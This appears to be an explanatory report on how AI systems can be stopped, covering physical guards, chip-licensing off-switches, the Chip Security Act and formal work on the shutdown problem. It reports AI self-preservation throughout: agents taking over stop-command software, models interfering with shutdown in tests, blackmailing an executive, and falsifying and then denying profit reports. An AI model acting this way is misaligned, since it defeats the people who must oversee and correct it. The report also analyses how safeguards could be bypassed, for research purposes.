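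The Welchia worm, released in August 2003, is a discouraging precedent. It removed another worm, Blaster, and installed the Windows update that blocked it. But Welchia searched for computers so aggressively that it overloaded networks, and administrators had to remove it too. Welchia was a simple program, and an AI able to outwit another AI would be much harder to predict.

All three options perform badly partly because Vermeer considered only what one country could do quickly on its own. He left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres or separating parts of a network, which would do much less damage if authorities knew where the copies were. Governments that had agreed on procedures beforehand could take such measures in many places at once, before the copies spread beyond the data centres.

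## Can an AI system have a governor that does not depend on its software?

Most ways of stopping an AI system send a command through software, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents had partly taken over the software that carried the stop command. A turbine's overspeed trip avoids this problem because it works with a weight and a spring. An AI system that drives a physical machine can have the same kind of protection. If the system's product is information, physical devices can limit how much it does, but they can't detect whether what it does is harmful.

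### Machines that an AI controls

Suppose an AI model moves a robot arm in a warehouse. A torque limiter is a clutch between the motor and the joint that slips when the twisting force passes a set value. If it slips at 120 newton-metres and the arm is 0.8 metres long, the tip can push steadily with at most 150 newtons, about the weight of a 15-kilogram load:

120 / 0.8 = 150 newtons

A fence keeps people out of a robot arm's reach, an interlock cuts the motors' power when someone opens the gate, and a hardwired emergency stop lets someone cut the power from outside the fence. These devices work the same way whether the controller is a simple program or a large AI model, and the controller cannot change them.

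Each device protects only against the hazard it was built for. The torque limiter does little to reduce the blow from an arm that is already moving, because that depends on the arm's mass and speed. If the moving part behaves like a 5-kilogram mass, it carries 10 joules of energy at 2 metres a second and 40 joules at 4, so the arm also needs a speed limit. None of these limits prevents the model from packing the wrong medicine.

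For some machines, designers also have to create a safe state. A flying drone falls if it loses power, so cutting the motors only makes sense if something else slows its fall, such as a parachute that an electromagnet holds shut until the power is cut.

### What a guard has to sense

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar arrangement for AI components generally, because engineers seldom understand how a trained model works and testing it from outside gives very low confidence in it. They propose a guard, a separate, simpler component that checks the system as it runs and intervenes when necessary.

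A guard is most useful when a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, planning a robot's fastest route through a busy warehouse is difficult, but checking that the route avoids a closed aisle is simple. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards in the company and government AI safety frameworks they examined in 2024. Those frameworks relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

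A guard needs something to measure, though it does not need to understand the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a few external measurements can be enough, just as temperature, breathing and heart rate indicate an animal's health. The measured quantity has to change early enough for the guard to act before the harm occurs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the protection must include a recovery action that returns the system to its permitted limits.

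A guard that works independently of a vehicle's software must detect obstacles early enough for the vehicle to stop. A vehicle that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and 40 metres from 20. If the guard takes 0.2 seconds to react, it must detect an obstacle at least 12 metres away at the lower speed and 44 metres away at the higher. A bumper switch is simple and reliable, but it detects an obstacle only on contact, so it can protect people only from slow vehicles.

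Better sensing often reintroduces AI. Distinguishing a pedestrian from a shadow at 44 metres may take a camera and a trained model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* allows AI in such a sensor but not in the guards, because engineers might be unable to verify what guards containing AI will do. This division is sensible, but even the simplest guard will fail if the sensor misses the pedestrian. If the vehicle drives more slowly where people are likely to be, the guard can rely on cruder sensors.

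General-purpose models are harder to guard because their developers don't know where customers will use them, so the people who build each application have to identify its dangers. For an agent that pays invoices, the bank could refuse payments to unlisted suppliers and stop all payments once the daily total reached $50,000. That guard is software, but the agent cannot change it without breaking into the bank's systems. The guard would not detect a false invoice for $900 from a listed supplier.

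### Physical limits on a system that produces information

Electricity is the easiest quantity to limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposals for controlling AI through hardware and gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. The same training would have taken at least three times as long on a supply limited to 50 kilowatts, regardless of the software.

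A power limit cannot distinguish training an AI from simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often detecting training from electricity use produces false alarms. Even a low limit would not prevent all harm, because an open-weight model that can break into poorly protected computers may need only one or two chips, which use less power than many electric kettles.

Power is more useful for stopping a system than for detecting danger. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), outsiders could use a data centre's power consumption or thermal images to check that its operators had unplugged it, if they also knew what generators it had. The paper recommends keeping AI chips away from other important computing, because unplugging a shared building would stop both.

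Another proposal is to limit the connections between chips, since a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data quickly. Ansari describes one version that would allow chips to exchange less than a gigabyte a second with chips outside an approved group. No chips have such a limit built in. The limit may also not help for long, because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary Internet speeds.

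A slow physical link protects model weights from theft better than a traffic limit set in software, because an intruder has to replace equipment to send data faster. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, and the only way out of the data centre is a cable whose equipment cannot send more than 10 megabits a second:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

1.6 × 10¹³ bits / 10⁷ bits per second = 1.6 million seconds ≈ 18.5 days

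The same link can carry about 200,000 words of plain text a second, which is enough to answer thousands of users at once. It would be too slow for a service that produces a lot of video.

The delay is much shorter for anything smaller than the full weights:

| What leaves over the link | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 2 terabytes | 18.5 days |
| The same weights, stored with a quarter of the precision | 500 gigabytes | 4.6 days |
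| A small model | 25 gigabytes | 5.6 hours |
| A database of customer records | 1 gigabyte | 13 minutes |
| A program for attacking other computers | 10 kilobytes | 8 milliseconds |

A slow link only delays a transfer, which gives someone time to notice and stop it. Like any limit on traffic, it does nothing about a disk that an employee carries out. It also fails if there is a second cable that somebody has forgotten. It would not have interfered much with July's attack on Hugging Face, because passwords and commands are small enough to cross a slow link quickly.

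A device without a computer can also measure time. A clockwork timer could hold a data centre's power switch closed for 24 hours, then cut the power unless a person had rewound it. This is like the train's dead-man handle with a longer interval, and it has the same weakness, because the timer detects only that somebody wound it. If winding it becomes routine, people will do it without checking anything. The AI can also do a great deal of damage in 24 hours.

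None of these limits can detect a convincing lie, a flaw hidden in software or instructions for making a weapon, because producing them takes no more power, bandwidth or time than producing harmless text of the same length. A turbine's speed is itself the danger, but no comparable quantity rises as an AI's answers become more dangerous. People or other software therefore have to detect most of the dangers, though physical devices can still make sure that the system stops once somebody decides to stop it.

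In *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) argue for putting that part of the switch beyond the AI's reach. They assume a future AI that can alter any software and steal any key stored in it. Some researchers have argued that nobody could contain such a system, but Wittkotter and Yampolskiy reply that those arguments concern safeguards written into the AI's own code. They propose "watchdog" devices that are physically separate from a computer's main processor and operating system, and dead-man switches that act if tampered with.

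Keeping the protection separate is good engineering, but Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want it on devices worldwide, and that would be an enormous undertaking. A flaw in a widely used watchdog would also affect a huge number of devices at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Putting the switch only into the specialised chips that run large AI models would be more manageable.

### Off-switches inside AI chips

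Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip that stops working unless somebody keeps renewing its licence. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, are spread across the chip. Each one performs a simple but necessary job, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right, and refuses to do it without permission. The process has six steps:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, so the chip can't do useful work.
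2. Each block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The chip's owner sends the nonces to an authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of countries.
4. If the authoriser approves, it signs each nonce with a secret key. The signed nonce is the licence.
5. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
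6. Every operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops, and the chip's calculations fail.

An old licence is useless because it matches an old nonce, and with 128-bit random nonces the chance of a repeat is negligible. A thief who unplugs a chip also loses its remaining allowance.

The allowance is measured in operations. If a block performs a billion operations a second, a licence for 86.4 trillion operations lasts one day. An owner could make the same licence last two days by running the chip at half speed.

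Petrie chose an expiring licence because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip hidden in a shielded building with no Internet connection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an earlier paper that Petrie co-wrote, calls an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off switch, since the owner controls what information reaches the device and could block a stop signal, but would gain nothing by blocking a licence.

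The large number of blocks makes physical tampering difficult. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. If an attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of bypassing each block without damaging the chip, and the attempts are independent, the chance of bypassing all 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000. An attacker might still be able to use a chip with a few blocks locked. However, Petrie's aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and the attacker would have to repeat the work on every chip.

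A stolen signing key would defeat every block at once, and so might a mistake in their shared design. Petrie suggests countermeasures, including different keys for different batches of chips and several kinds of block on each chip, some of which would use no cryptography.

The design falls between the mechanical governor and the software command. A security block is a digital circuit, but it has no program for an AI to rewrite. It is also fail-safe, because the chip stops if it loses power or stops receiving licences, much as a turbine stops when it loses oil pressure. But renewing a licence depends on computers and people outside the chip, and someone who takes over the authoriser's computers can issue licences without touching the chip. The chip also does not sense danger, so it is closer to a dead-man handle than to a governor.

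Chip licensing would also be a slow emergency stop. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not halt legitimate work. Even if the authoriser issues daily licences, a chip in constant use can run for another 23 hours when a danger is discovered an hour after the latest licence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July needed less than half a day to start running their own commands on its servers. Chip licences are much better suited to dealing with stolen chips and to keeping a system off after a faster method has stopped it.

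Nobody has built a working prototype of such a chip, though Ansari classes embedded off-switches as technically plausible. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to 4 years and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips had them, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Older chips would keep working without licences. Chip designers would have to cooperate, and outsiders would need to inspect the designs and the factories before they could trust the result. Petrie also warns that operators of data centres with no outside connection may object to sending out even the roughly 10 kilobytes that the nonces require.

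A simpler version could be built sooner by adapting security features that AI chips already have, though it would be easier to defeat. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then do the work of 1,000, which is too little for the largest training runs but enough to run many copies of a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests delivering licences on physical media as well as digitally, so a data centre could renew them without an Internet connection.

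### A way in for attackers and a tool of coercion

On 31 July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied the claim in August, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

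In Nvidia's statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber also argues that built-in kill switches should never exist. Hospitals use the company's processors in CT scanners, and airports use them in radar systems, so he says a switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He also cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it undermined people's confidence in the systems that used it.

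Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, because foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can disable. But the danger is real, as the Triton attackers showed when they targeted a safety system. A switch that can stop thousands of data centres would be a much more valuable target.

Tests of electric buses in Norway showed how a manufacturer can end up with this power even if nobody asked for an off switch. The transport operator Ruter tested a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and an older Dutch one in a mine, away from outside signals. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could access its bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus. The Dutch bus could not receive software updates remotely.

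Yutong disputes this. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company's statement that remote updates need the operator's approval and do not affect the vehicle's controls. Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) adds a statement from the Danish operator Movia that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus, and that the problem concerns all vehicles with such electronics. Movia's statement is about driving a bus remotely, so it does not contradict Ruter's main finding, which is about stopping one. Nobody reported that a manufacturer had stopped a bus.

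Ruter responded by planning firewalls that keep control local and a delay on incoming signals so that it can inspect updates before they reach a bus. These defences work because the bus keeps running if it receives nothing. A chip that needs a licence would stop if its owner blocked the connection. This makes the licence hard to evade, but it also makes it a stronger means of coercion. A government that controlled the licences could threaten another country's hospitals and banks by refusing to renew them.

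The designers can reply that Nvidia's criticism is strongest against secret backdoors, whereas the licensing circuits could be public and open to inspection. If an attacker only cut the connection, the chips would keep working until their licences expired, which would leave time to deliver new licences by satellite or on a disk. Lawmakers could also limit the requirement to chips for large AI data centres and leave out medical scanners and radar.

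The reply to the threat of coercion is to divide control among several governments. Suppose five governments each hold a key. In a given year, each key has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen, and each government has a 1 per cent chance of being unable to sign when a licence is due. If these events are independent, the results depend on how many signatures a licence needs:

| Signatures needed | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Chance that thieves can issue licences | Chance that nobody can renew |
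|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | Five | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Three of five | Three | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| All five | One | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* includes the option of letting chips run with a licence from any one government in a set. That protects owners well against coercion but makes the switch nearly useless, because one friendly government could keep the chips running. Requiring licences from a majority of the governments is a more reasonable compromise, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail, and expects many states to reject any system that concentrates the power to disable their chips.

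These replies are good reasons to keep studying chip licences, but not yet to require them. The switch does not exist, so the people who would rely on it cannot test it, and a mistake built into hardware could take years to fix.

### What American law may require

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which is meant to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. The bill would require a way to check where exported chips are, but not a way to turn them off.

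One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server that sent the message. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

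The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could do the tracking. Foster concedes that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

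By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed had agreed to keep the act in the final text. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The same week, Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use software that can track the chips.

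The requirement may turn out to be weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and would accept periodic inspections instead of electronic tracking. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who knew when inspectors were coming could move the chips first. This is a fair criticism of scheduled inspections, though the department could choose a stricter method.

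Location checks could later become part of an off switch if chips stopped working outside approved countries. That would require a further decision by lawmakers and a mechanism inside the chip to enforce it.

### The three designs compared

Of the three devices in the table, only the mechanical trip senses the danger itself. The chip licence is best at keeping a system stopped, and only the software command can stop a single harmful agent while everything else keeps running.

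| Step | Mechanical overspeed trip | Chip licence | Software stop command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A weight in the shaft moves when the turbine runs too fast | None in the chip; people or other systems must notice the danger | Monitoring software or a person notices the danger |
| Decision | The strength of the spring, which engineers chose beforehand | The authoriser refuses to renew the licence | An operator decides, or a program applies a rule |
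| Signal | The weight strikes a trigger, and oil pressure falls | None; the licence runs out | A message travels over the developer's network |
| Actuator | Springs close the steam valves | Security blocks halt the chip's calculations | The control plane ends the model's processes or blocks access |
| Staying stopped | Until a person resets the trip | Until the authoriser issues a new licence | Until someone, or some program, with enough access restarts the system |

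## Would a capable AI system let itself be switched off?

If an AI system can access the software that carries a stop command, the command may work only if the system doesn't tamper with that software. A system that plans ahead to finish a task might benefit from disabling its off switch. Researchers disagree about how likely that is and how to prevent it.

### Why a system might avoid shutdown

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a robot would probably adopt self-preservation as a subgoal. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), he reasoned that even a robot indifferent to its own survival has to avoid destruction if being destroyed would keep it from reaching its goal.

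Stuart Russell, who co-wrote that paper, gave the best-known example, which *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes. A machine has the task of fetching coffee and, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If the machine is intelligent enough, it understands that it will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch becomes a step in fetching the coffee.

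Suppose the robot scores 1 point for delivering the coffee and estimates a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.95. If disabling the switch guarantees delivery but loses 0.01 points for the time it takes, the expected score is 0.99. The robot will therefore disable the switch, although nothing in its score refers to survival.

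Conitzer cites an experiment in which game-playing agents were rewarded only for seeing something new. Death only sent them back to the start of the game, but they learned to avoid it because the start had become too familiar to earn much reward.

The argument is weaker for systems with more than one goal. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that a system may also value people's wishes. If the coffee robot loses 10 points for disobeying its owner, disabling the switch is a terrible choice. He adds that a catastrophe would ruin many of a system's goals, so the system might have good reason to accept a shutdown that prevented one. Thorstad is right that the argument needs further assumptions about what a system values and how much, but developers cannot yet read those values from a model's weights. A system that did not foresee the catastrophe would also not have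 this reason to accept a shutdown.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár made a more mathematical argument in 2023. Many different goals would produce the same behaviour in the situations a system met in training, and Krakovna and Kramár assume the system is equally likely to have learned any of these goals. Suppose the system cares about the distant future, and a new situation offers shutdown and nine other lasting outcomes. Shutdown will be the best of the ten for only about one goal in ten.

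Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. His criticism fits what researchers know about language models, which usually apply what they have learned to similar cases. It also suggests including plenty of shutdown requests in training.

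### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the problem as a game between a robot and a person. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it is uncertain what would do that. It is considering an action, which it can take at once without consulting the person. It can also switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

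Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The options are then worth:

Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switching off: 0

Deferring to a reliable person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because a reliable person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. The robot learns something about what the person wants from their decision. It would learn nothing about this from a switch that lightning might trip at random, so it would have no such reason to leave that switch working.

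Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e

With an error rate of 10 per cent, deferring is still worth 4.6. It remains the best option until the error rate reaches about 43 per cent, above which the robot does better to switch itself off.

The result changes if the robot is more confident. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. Deferring is better only if e, the person's error rate, is below about 2 per cent.

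| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a reliable person | Error rate below which deferring is best | What the robot does above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% | Acts |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% | Acts |

Few people are right 98 per cent of the time in an emergency. A robot that is 99 per cent sure will ignore the person even if it is wrong, which is when the person most needs the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, if people sometimes choose badly, a robot has a reason to keep its switch only if it is uncertain about their wishes, so developers should avoid models that ignore uncertainty.

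Designers can't solve this by making a robot doubt everything. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra doubt makes it more willing to defer but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

Sometimes a machine should ignore a person who tries to switch it off. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a system much more capable than its operators might reason about all of them in the same way.

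### When deferring is not the best choice

The game's conclusion is reassuring only if the robot can trust what the person tells it. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that slight distrust is enough to change the result. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking it without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, she approves nine times in ten, and the hotel is then worth 45 on average. Asking her is therefore worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5, which is only 0.5 more than booking without asking.

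Now suppose that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε. The value of asking becomes:

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

If the chance ε that Alice's answer misleads Rob is above about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better by booking without asking. The answer might mislead him because he misheard it, or because Alice lied or doesn't know what she wants. A more confident Rob would stop asking at a lower ε.

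Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that human error weakens the robot's reason to defer. Their game was attractive because designers would not have to specify people's wishes correctly, since the robot would accept correction. Neth's main point is that if the robot's willingness to defer depends on its starting beliefs about those wishes, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

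Neth also doubts that an AI system would always value information. The standard proof that free information can't hurt assumes that a system chooses the option with the highest expected value and is certain to update its beliefs by the exact rules of probability. Exact updating takes too much computing for complex problems, so real systems can only approximate it. A system that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may also reasonably avoid evidence that might mislead it.

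Neth argues that even if such failures are rare, a single one could be serious if the action is irreversible. The example, borrowed from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. People would want to hear about that plan before the system acted, however confident it was.

A system may also bypass people because it knows something they don't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system. Only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

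| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with the old version refuses, because running the code would be worth −1 on average, and a person with the new version approves, because it would be worth +2. The average result is 1. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. The best plan therefore sometimes bypasses the person, even though the assistant shares the person's aims completely and the person makes no mistakes.

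If the assistant could say which code it had, asking every time would be worth 2 on average, the highest possible result, so full reporting removes the problem. But Garber and colleagues also found cases in which limited communication, or giving the person more information, made the AI defer less. These results come from a game with one decision and no penalty for asking, so they are more useful as a caution against simple remedies than as a prediction of what a real system would do.

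### Designing a system that accepts a stop

The term "corrigibility" comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. They wanted a system that does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and that tolerates or helps their attempts to change it or switch it off. It should also tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, and keep itself correctable as it develops.

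Designers could try to get a system to accept shutdown by ensuring that it loses nothing when switched off. If the system expects 100 points from continuing, they credit it with 100 points when somebody switches it off. Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, an undated talk, defends this idea against Omohundro's doubts, arguing that designers choose the value of being off and can keep it equal to the value of being on.

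According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares's group found that such adjustments could at best make a robot indifferent to being switched off. An indifferent robot has no reason to resist shutdown, but it also has no reason to protect the switch. It will leave a broken shutdown button unrepaired if fixing it would lower its score by one point.

Tyler also raises the problem of what has to stop before a system counts as off. A system may build other machines or hire outside help that could continue its work after it has stopped. The program that OpenAI's agents left on Hugging Face's servers in July is a small example. Tyler suggests first putting the system into a quiet state in which it gains only by ending its earlier activities, including those of its helpers.

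In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a different question, which they called safe interruptibility. A system that is still learning may draw the wrong lesson from being stopped. If someone halts a delivery robot whenever it goes near a busy loading bay, the robot may learn to avoid that person, because it earns no reward while it stands still. Orseau and Armstrong treated each stop as a temporary replacement of the robot's normal behaviour. They showed that some learning methods then reach the same final behaviour as if nobody had interfered, provided the stops are not too frequent.

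The main objection is that this research concerns what a system learns from past stops and does not show that a system with a reason to avoid the next stop would accept it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore call the two lines of research complementary.

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley calls a system "shutdownable" if it shuts down when people want it to. As Thorstad explains, Thornley wants a system that stops when someone presses the button, doesn't try to cause or prevent this, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Under six assumptions, Thornley proved that a system will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the results of staying on, and will press the button itself if it prefers the results of stopping, so only a system with neither preference will leave the button alone.

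Thornley's solution is to give the system incomplete preferences. It compares two runs only if they last equally long. Among five-hour runs it prefers the one that earns the most, but it has no preference between any five-hour run and any two-hour run. This differs from a tie, which one extra coin would break. The system would still have no preference between a two-hour run that earns one coin and a five-hour run that earns 100. It also has no reason to pay for more time, because paying would leave it with fewer coins whatever the length of the run.

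Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, tested the idea in 2026 with simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. In their game, pressing a button delayed the shutdown. The researchers rewarded the agents for varying the length of their runs, and the agents learned to choose long and short runs about equally often. In runs of each length, they collected nearly as many coins as possible.

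Thorstad objects that people usually want a system to prefer longer runs when it can do more good in them. Suppose a short run earns one coin and a long run earns 100. An agent that always chooses the long run earns 100, while one that chooses each half the time averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. Little would be lost if the only way to run for longer were to interfere with the switch, but a robot with no preference for longer runs also wouldn't reliably recharge its battery, so it would not be much use.

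He also thinks that Thornley's theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but it drops it when he asks. A person's urgent request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, and an AI system that cares about the result should take it into account. This is a good reply for systems that give human warnings enough weight. But in the off-switch game, a robot that is 99 per cent sure of itself ignores a person who errs 3 per cent of the time, even though helping that person is its only aim.

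### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer's proposal takes the opposite approach, giving the system a primary goal of shutting itself down and a secondary goal of being useful. Others had already discussed making shutdown the primary goal, most fully Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson. Two barriers surround the system, with the shutdown button between them. The outer barrier is as strong as possible, while the inner one is weak enough that any dangerous ability would let the system through to the button.

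A system without dangerous abilities can't reach the button that switches it off, so it works on its secondary goal. If it becomes more capable than its developers expected, it gets through the inner barrier and switches itself off. For example, the developers could set up a web page that switches the system off when it visits. If the system gained unrestricted web access, it would go straight to that page. Conitzer compares the arrangement to a safety valve that opens at a certain pressure.

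The system might choose a destructive way to shut itself down, or take time to help other AI systems do the same. Conitzer therefore wants a fast and harmless route to the button that the system can use as soon as it is able to. He lists four conditions under which the arrangement would keep developers from ever building a dangerous system:

- Every dangerous ability has a weaker version that is enough to reach the button.
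- Developers test systems in small steps, so that none jumps past the warning level.
- The system really does press the button as soon as it can.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

The last condition is the least likely to hold. A company whose product keeps switching itself off has a strong incentive to strengthen the inner barrier and try again, and each repair delays the next warning. People might also depend on a system for years before it reached the button and switched itself off without notice. Conitzer offers the idea as an addition to other methods and warns against false confidence in it.

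### What language models did in tests

These arguments mostly concern idealised systems that calculate the value of every option. Neth concedes that today's language models are not obviously built this way, so experiments are a better guide to how these models behave.

In the best-known study, from 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems, which it could do only by interfering with the shutdown. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

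Instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that this applied even if the task was unfinished lowered Grok 4's rate to 67 per cent, and telling it that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered it to 2 per cent.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) gives a less favourable summary of the same study, which covered more than 100,000 trials. It reports that some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs despite explicit instructions to allow it. The figures probably describe different versions of the instructions. If so, the result depends heavily on their wording. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Palisade also tested a robot and again found that instructions reduced the resistance but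 did not end it.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that the models may have resisted simply because it was unclear which instruction took priority. The models had a task to finish, and nothing suggested that the shutdown mattered more. Thorstad reports that in the researchers' own tests on three leading models, the resistance disappeared when the researchers explained exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

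This second result is strong evidence against a survival motive, because a system that wanted to survive should have resisted more when it learned that a replacement was coming. It is weaker evidence against Omohundro's argument, which doesn't depend on one. A model that interferes with a shutdown because it still has problems to solve is behaving like the coffee robot. It is encouraging that clear instructions changed the behaviour so easily.

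Thorstad is cautious about Palisade's results because the study used a single task in which resistance did no serious harm, and because Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions. He thinks the other models' results may count as evidence against widespread resistance. But when many agents are running, a stop command needs a very low failure rate. If 1,200 agents receive the command and 2 per cent ignore it, 24 keep working.

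Other experiments put models under more pressure. Anthropic placed leading models in a simulated company that planned to retire them. *The Law of Stop* reports that the models blackmailed the executive responsible in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. In a deliberately extreme version, most were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved his life. In SurvivalBench, a 2026 benchmark of 1,000 scenarios, models also chose unethical ways to keep running. In a related case study, financial agents facing dismissal falsified profit reports, then denied it. *The Law of Stop* points out that these experiments show such behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

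*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a more careful test, in which models judge whether one piece of software should replace another. Each case has two versions, one where the model is the software already in use and one where it is the proposed replacement. If the model objects to the cost of switching only when it would be the one replaced, its judgement is biased. This avoids the ambiguity in Palisade's test because only the model's role changes between versions.

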